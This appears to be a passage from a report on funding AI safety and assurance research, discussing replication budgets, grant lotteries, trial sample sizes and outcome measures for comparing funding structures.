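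Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs get easier to produce, the hard part becomes writing the specification and modelling the system. They work for a company that sells verification, but the tests by Vempaty and colleagues support their argument. ARIA's call cites a benchmark in which ordinary language models, given a specification, produced verified code for 82% of tasks in Dafny and 27% in Lean. ARIA also gives incomplete specifications as a reason for hiring a red team to attack software that already has proofs.

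A funder that used to pay experts to write proofs should therefore spend some of the savings on people who check specifications. These checkers could supply examples of wrong answers and make sure the specification rejects them. The advice applies to both theory and ordinary software. Measuring how often a monitor catches real attackers still requires an experiment, although a proof could show that the monitor's code does what its designers intended.

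### How large a share?

Suppose a funder has £10 million, each new study or replication costs £0.5 million, and the odds that an idea is true are 1 to 10. If the funder spends everything on new studies, it can expect 2.4 positive results from 20 studies. About 1.5 of these results will be true and 0.9 false, but the funder won't know which are which.

If the funder replicates every positive result, it can afford about 18 new studies and two replications. It can expect one true result that passes both tests and only 0.04 false ones. Checking takes about 11% of the budget, because most new studies find nothing and need no replication. The funder loses some true results, mostly because the replications miss them, but it could reduce this loss by paying for larger replications.

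This works only if researchers report their negative results. If 90% of studies had positive results, as the social science papers suggest they might, replicating every positive result would take 47% of the budget. A funder could lower that cost by accepting negative results without penalty and requiring researchers to state their main analysis before they start. Otherwise it would have to check only the most important results.

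A tenth of the budget is a reasonable starting point for checking new research that nobody relies on yet. ARIA's red team will get a similar share, 10% to 15% of the cybersecurity money, but nobody has shown that this is enough. Funders should spend much more on checking methods that governments or developers are about to use, possibly as much as the original research cost. A 96% chance of being right is far too low for a method that someone will use to control a dangerous model, though it may be good enough for a journal article. A second successful replication would cut the chance of error from about 4% to 0.2%, provided that the teams don't all use the same faulty test.

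## How could funders find out which structure works for assurance?

A funder that pays a second team to repeat an experiment could also test how it chooses and supports projects. Bendiscioli, Firpo and colleagues warn in *Research funder's handbook* that trying something new isn't a proper experiment unless the funder also sets up a way to learn from it. Stafford, one of the handbook's co-authors, expects a funder experiment to have a design that can separate cause from coincidence, a main outcome and analysis declared in advance, and a commitment to publish the results whatever they are.

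### Designs a safety funder could run

The least disruptive design is a partial lottery, in which the funder decides only the close cases by chance and then tracks both the winners and the losers.

The funder should decide in advance which proposals enter the draw, because panels rarely use a lottery if they can avoid it. *Face-to-face panel meetings versus remote evaluation of fellowship applications* reports a Swiss study in which panels drew lots for only 8 of 134 applications. At that rate, six of the 101 proposals on the Alignment Project's shortlist would have entered the draw. A statistical rule can work better than leaving the choice to panels. *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation* (Heyard, Ott and colleagues, 2021) describes one that estimates each proposal's rank with a margin of uncertainty, and enters every proposal whose margin overlaps the funding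 line.

One reviewer's opinion can still matter a lot for proposals at the edge of the draw. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2026) found that changing one review by one point could move a proposal's chance of selection by more than 30 percentage points under existing lottery designs. The paper proposes a lottery in which the chance rises steadily with the score. With two awards for four proposals, the chances might be 0%, 20%, 80% and 100%. Winners would then tend to have better scores than losers, but an analyst who knows the exact chances can correct for this by giving unlikely results more weight. A proposal that won with a 20% chance would count four times as much as one that won with an 80% chance.

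A funder that won't award grants by lottery can compare proposals just above the funding line with those just below it, as Howell did for energy firms. It only has to keep the scores and find out what the rejected teams did next. The method works less well if a board reorders proposals after scoring, and the Alignment Project's awards went through a moderation board.

Funders can also use extra money to fund some proposals that fall just below their usual cutoff. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) describes how a US government institute for heart and lung research did this with money from an economic stimulus law. The 165 grants it funded below the usual cutoff had a citation impact per dollar that was not measurably different from that of 458 grants above it. Coefficient Giving's budget is growing fast enough for it to try this deliberately.

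These designs measure how much a grant helps. To find out whether a different kind of grant would help more, a funder has to vary the grants. It could choose its winners as usual, then randomly assign each one two or four years of funding and, separately, £300,000 or £600,000. Every project would provide evidence on both length and size, and nobody would lose a grant because of the draw. But everyone would have applied to the same call, so the trial would miss any effect of the terms on who applies, which Myers and Tham think matters more. To measure that effect, the funder would have to advertise different terms in different calls and compare dozens of calls instead of dozens of projects.

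To compare a panel with a programme manager, a funder could let both choose from the same shortlist and fund every project that either wants. Only the projects they disagree on can show which of them chooses better. If each picks 60 of 101 proposals and they agree on 45, that leaves 15 projects on each side to compare. The funder would also need to separate the effect of choosing projects from the effect of managing them, for example by drawing lots for which projects the manager supervises. Several managers with modest budgets would give a fairer test than one manager, whose good results could come from unusual talent rather than from the funding structure.

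Researchers can compare some selection rules without funding anything. Wang took 10,625 papers rejected by ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and checked which rules would have picked the ones later cited most. Papers with the best average scores ranked 7.75 percentile points higher in citations than papers with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer, which is the signal a golden ticket relies on. Choosing papers by one reviewer's enthusiasm did about as well as a lottery. A real golden ticket scheme might do better, because these reviewers were judging finished papers and had no scarce ticket to save for a favourite. A safety funder with good records could repeat the analysis on its own rejected proposals.

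### How many projects would a trial need?

The Alignment Project funded 60 of its 101 shortlisted proposals, which leaves 41 for comparison. Let 20% of funded projects produce an important result, compared with 10% of unfunded ones. For success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ in groups of *n*₁ and *n*₂ projects, the standard error of the difference is

SE = √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂) = √(0.16/60 + 0.09/41) ≈ 0.070

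and the chance of a statistically significant result is about

Φ((*p*₁ − *p*₂)/SE − 1.96) = Φ(−0.53) ≈ 30%

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The grants would have doubled the success rate, and the study would still probably miss it. Even a significant result would be misleading, because in groups this small only a gap of about 14 percentage points or more is significant, and the true gap is 10.

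The number of projects needed for 80% power depends heavily on how common the outcome is:

| Outcome | Worse structure | Better structure | Projects per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough | 1% | 2% | 2,300 |
| Important result | 10% | 20% | 200 |
| Main result holds when another team repeats it | 40% | 60% | 95 |
| Expert rating | Average | 0.4 standard deviations higher | 100 |

Four rounds the size of the Alignment Project would raise the chance of detecting the difference in important results from 30% to 82%. They would cost about £108 million, roughly a seventh of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026. These figures are for comparing funded projects with rejected ones, so the difference would include any head start the winners had. A lottery would remove that advantage, but it would take seven rounds if 60 proposals in each round entered a draw for 30 awards.

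Other safety funds are much smaller. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists a cohort of 11, and filling one group of 200 would take 19 such cohorts. No safety funder is likely to detect a difference in breakthroughs from its own open calls. Funders would have to pool their calls, measure a more common outcome, or both.

Pooling results works only if the funders measure the same things. *Randomisation in funding allocation* (Stafford, 2025) describes work on a standard set of outcomes for funder trials. Candidates include project quality, innovation and the time applicants spend. An analyst should also compare projects within each call before averaging across calls, because otherwise a fund that happened to support easier research would distort the result.

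### What should count as success?

Citation counts are easy to collect, but they take a long time to become informative, and the disruption index takes even longer. Methods that improve products also tend to get more citations, and a paper that discredits a method adds to that method's count.

Expert ratings are quicker. Someone has to remove names and acknowledgements first, because the experts should not know who funded the work or whether anyone did. Some experts will still recognise a well-known team. Experts will also disagree with each other, which makes any real difference between groups look smaller. If the Metascience Unit's reliability figures, 0.4 with three reviewers and 0.7 with nine, also hold for finished work, a true gap of 0.5 standard deviations would look like 0.5 × √0.4 ≈ 0.32 with three raters and 0.42 with nine. The trial would need 157 projects per group with three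 raters but only 90 with nine. Using nine raters would therefore mean 134 fewer projects across both groups, which would save about £60 million at the Alignment Project's average grant and require fewer than 700 extra reviews.

Raters also need a written account of every project, including those that failed. Grant terms can require a short final report, but rejected teams have no reason to write one. Paying each of the 41 teams £1,000 for a report would cost £41,000, about 0.15% of the £27 million round.

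Use of a team's methods by AI companies or government evaluators is closer to what a safety funder wants, but it is hard to observe. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, estimated how likely various safety projects were to influence official documents or company practice by the end of 2028. It repeatedly lowered its estimates because AI companies and governments seldom credit outside work. In one case, it thought organisations were already using a non-profit's tools privately, and that the real obstacle was getting two of them to say so publicly. A funder could ask companies in confidence each year which methods they use. Even then, this measure would favour teams with friends at the companies, and methods that are easy to adopt and don't make a company's model look unsafe.

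Replication tests whether a result is reliable, not whether it matters, so a funder that counted only successful replications would favour safe, dull work. Replicating one result from each of the 101 shortlisted projects, at £0.3 million each, would also cost more than the original grants. Funders could instead replicate a random sample and rerun the code for the rest, then count only the reliable results that the raters also thought important.

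Forecasts made before the grant make these outcomes more informative, but can't replace them. If forecasts of how well each project will do have a correlation of 0.5 with the outcomes, adjusting for them cuts the number of projects a study needs by about a quarter. FutureSearch also made separate forecasts for different levels of funding, which is what a donor wants to know. But each project gets only one level, so nobody can check the forecasts for the others. If a lottery sets the level, researchers can at least check whether the predicted difference between funded and unfunded projects was right on average.

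### Delay, fairness and other objections

Safety funders may feel they have no time for experiments. In *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding?*, Stafford, Rombach and colleagues (2023) calculated what a trial of lotteries would require for a British health research scheme. It would need 264 funded studies for 90% power. With 180 applications entering the trial each year, awarding the grants would take 7.3 years, and the first results on patients' health would arrive in about year 17.

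More than half of that time is the wait for an effect on patients, and several funders working together could shorten the rest. A safety funder could instead have experts rate the work after 18 months. The draw would take minutes at the end of a process that already lasts weeks, so it wouldn't delay any research. The objection holds for funders with only one or two rounds left, because the answer would come too late for them.

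Applicants may also think a lottery is unfair. New Zealand's health research council uses one to award grants for small, risky projects. In a survey of people who had applied for these grants, 25% thought random choice was inappropriate even for them, and support was lower for other kinds of grant (*The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding*). Winners supported the lottery more than losers did. Wellcome, a British charity that has used a lottery for grants to institutions, says in *The Luck of the Draw* that it probably wouldn't use one for individual researchers when it wants more say in judging which applications are best.

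*A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) criticises the way many funders draw lots among all proposals above a minimum standard, which can let a weaker proposal win while a clearly stronger one loses. Drawing lots only for close decisions largely avoids this. Applicants should know about the draw before they apply.

Rejected teams may find money elsewhere, which is a more serious problem for the statistics. If half of the unfunded teams get similar grants from someone else and do as well as the funded ones, the unfunded group's success rate rises from 10% to 15%. The trial would then need about 900 projects per group instead of 200. The Alignment Project's runners-up seem likely to find other funding, because the AI Security Institute's staff had already helped every shortlisted team improve its plans and budget.

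The smaller gap is the right measure for a funder that wants to know what its own money adds, because some of those projects would have gone ahead anyway. To learn how much a grant helped the research itself, the funder needs to know who else funded each project. The grantmaking.ai round, which gives small safety grants through Manifund, requires grantees to post public updates every quarter and to report other funding they receive during the round. A trial would need the same information from rejected teams for a year or two. This problem affects trials of grant length or size less, because every project in them has a grant.

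Findings about assurance research may also go out of date. A trial that started in 2024 would have compared teams whose members wrote most of their own code, and its results might not apply to teams that direct AI agents. Findings on some other questions, such as whether reviewers mark down unfamiliar ideas, should last longer. Funders could run a small lottery in every round and keep the outcome measures the same, so that they can give old results less weight as new ones arrive.

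### What safety funders have published

By December 2026, no AI safety funder appeared to have published a randomised comparison of funding structures. Funders have published success stories instead. Manifund argues that because giving depends on rare hits, "looking at a few successes can prove the value of our program". One example is the $143,000 that four of its regrantors gave in 2023 to start Timaeus, which later merged into Resolution. This may have been an excellent grant, but a list of successes leaves out the failures. Resolution's $160 million in funding shows that another funder was impressed, but that isn't a research result.

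Other funders have more experience with trials. The National Academies' *Experimental Approaches to Improving Research Funding Programs* (2024) mentions a database of more than 150 randomised trials in science, innovation and growth policy. The US National Science Foundation announced an Office of Metascience in September 2026 and has proposed trials of golden tickets, as Wang reports. UKRI, one of the Alignment Project's backers, has tested both lotteries and distributed review and could help design a trial for its next safety call.

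Public databases allow only simpler studies. Manifund's *Trace* collects AI safety grants from public sources, and Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 331 grants, with the regrantor who chose each one and their reasons. Anyone can use these to see who funds whom, then look up what the grantees produced. But the 22 regrantors averaged only 15 grants each, too few to tell a skilled regrantor from a lucky one. The databases also leave out rejected proposals and their scores, so researchers can't use them to compare projects above and below the funding cutoff.

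Some funders have enough applicants for a useful study. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report that the Long-Term Future Fund paid out 327 grants in 16 months and accepted half of the applications that passed its first screening, so it must have rejected roughly as many after closer review. Two groups of 327 would give a 95% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 20% and 10%. However, a study of grants averaging $37,000 would show little about how to fund large teams.

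Fifty-two of the fund's grantees asked for no public report, so the public record is incomplete even for funded work, and rejected applicants may have more reason to want privacy. If applicants consent, the fund could give its scores and decisions to an outside body such as RoRI, which could follow both grantees and rejected applicants without publishing names.
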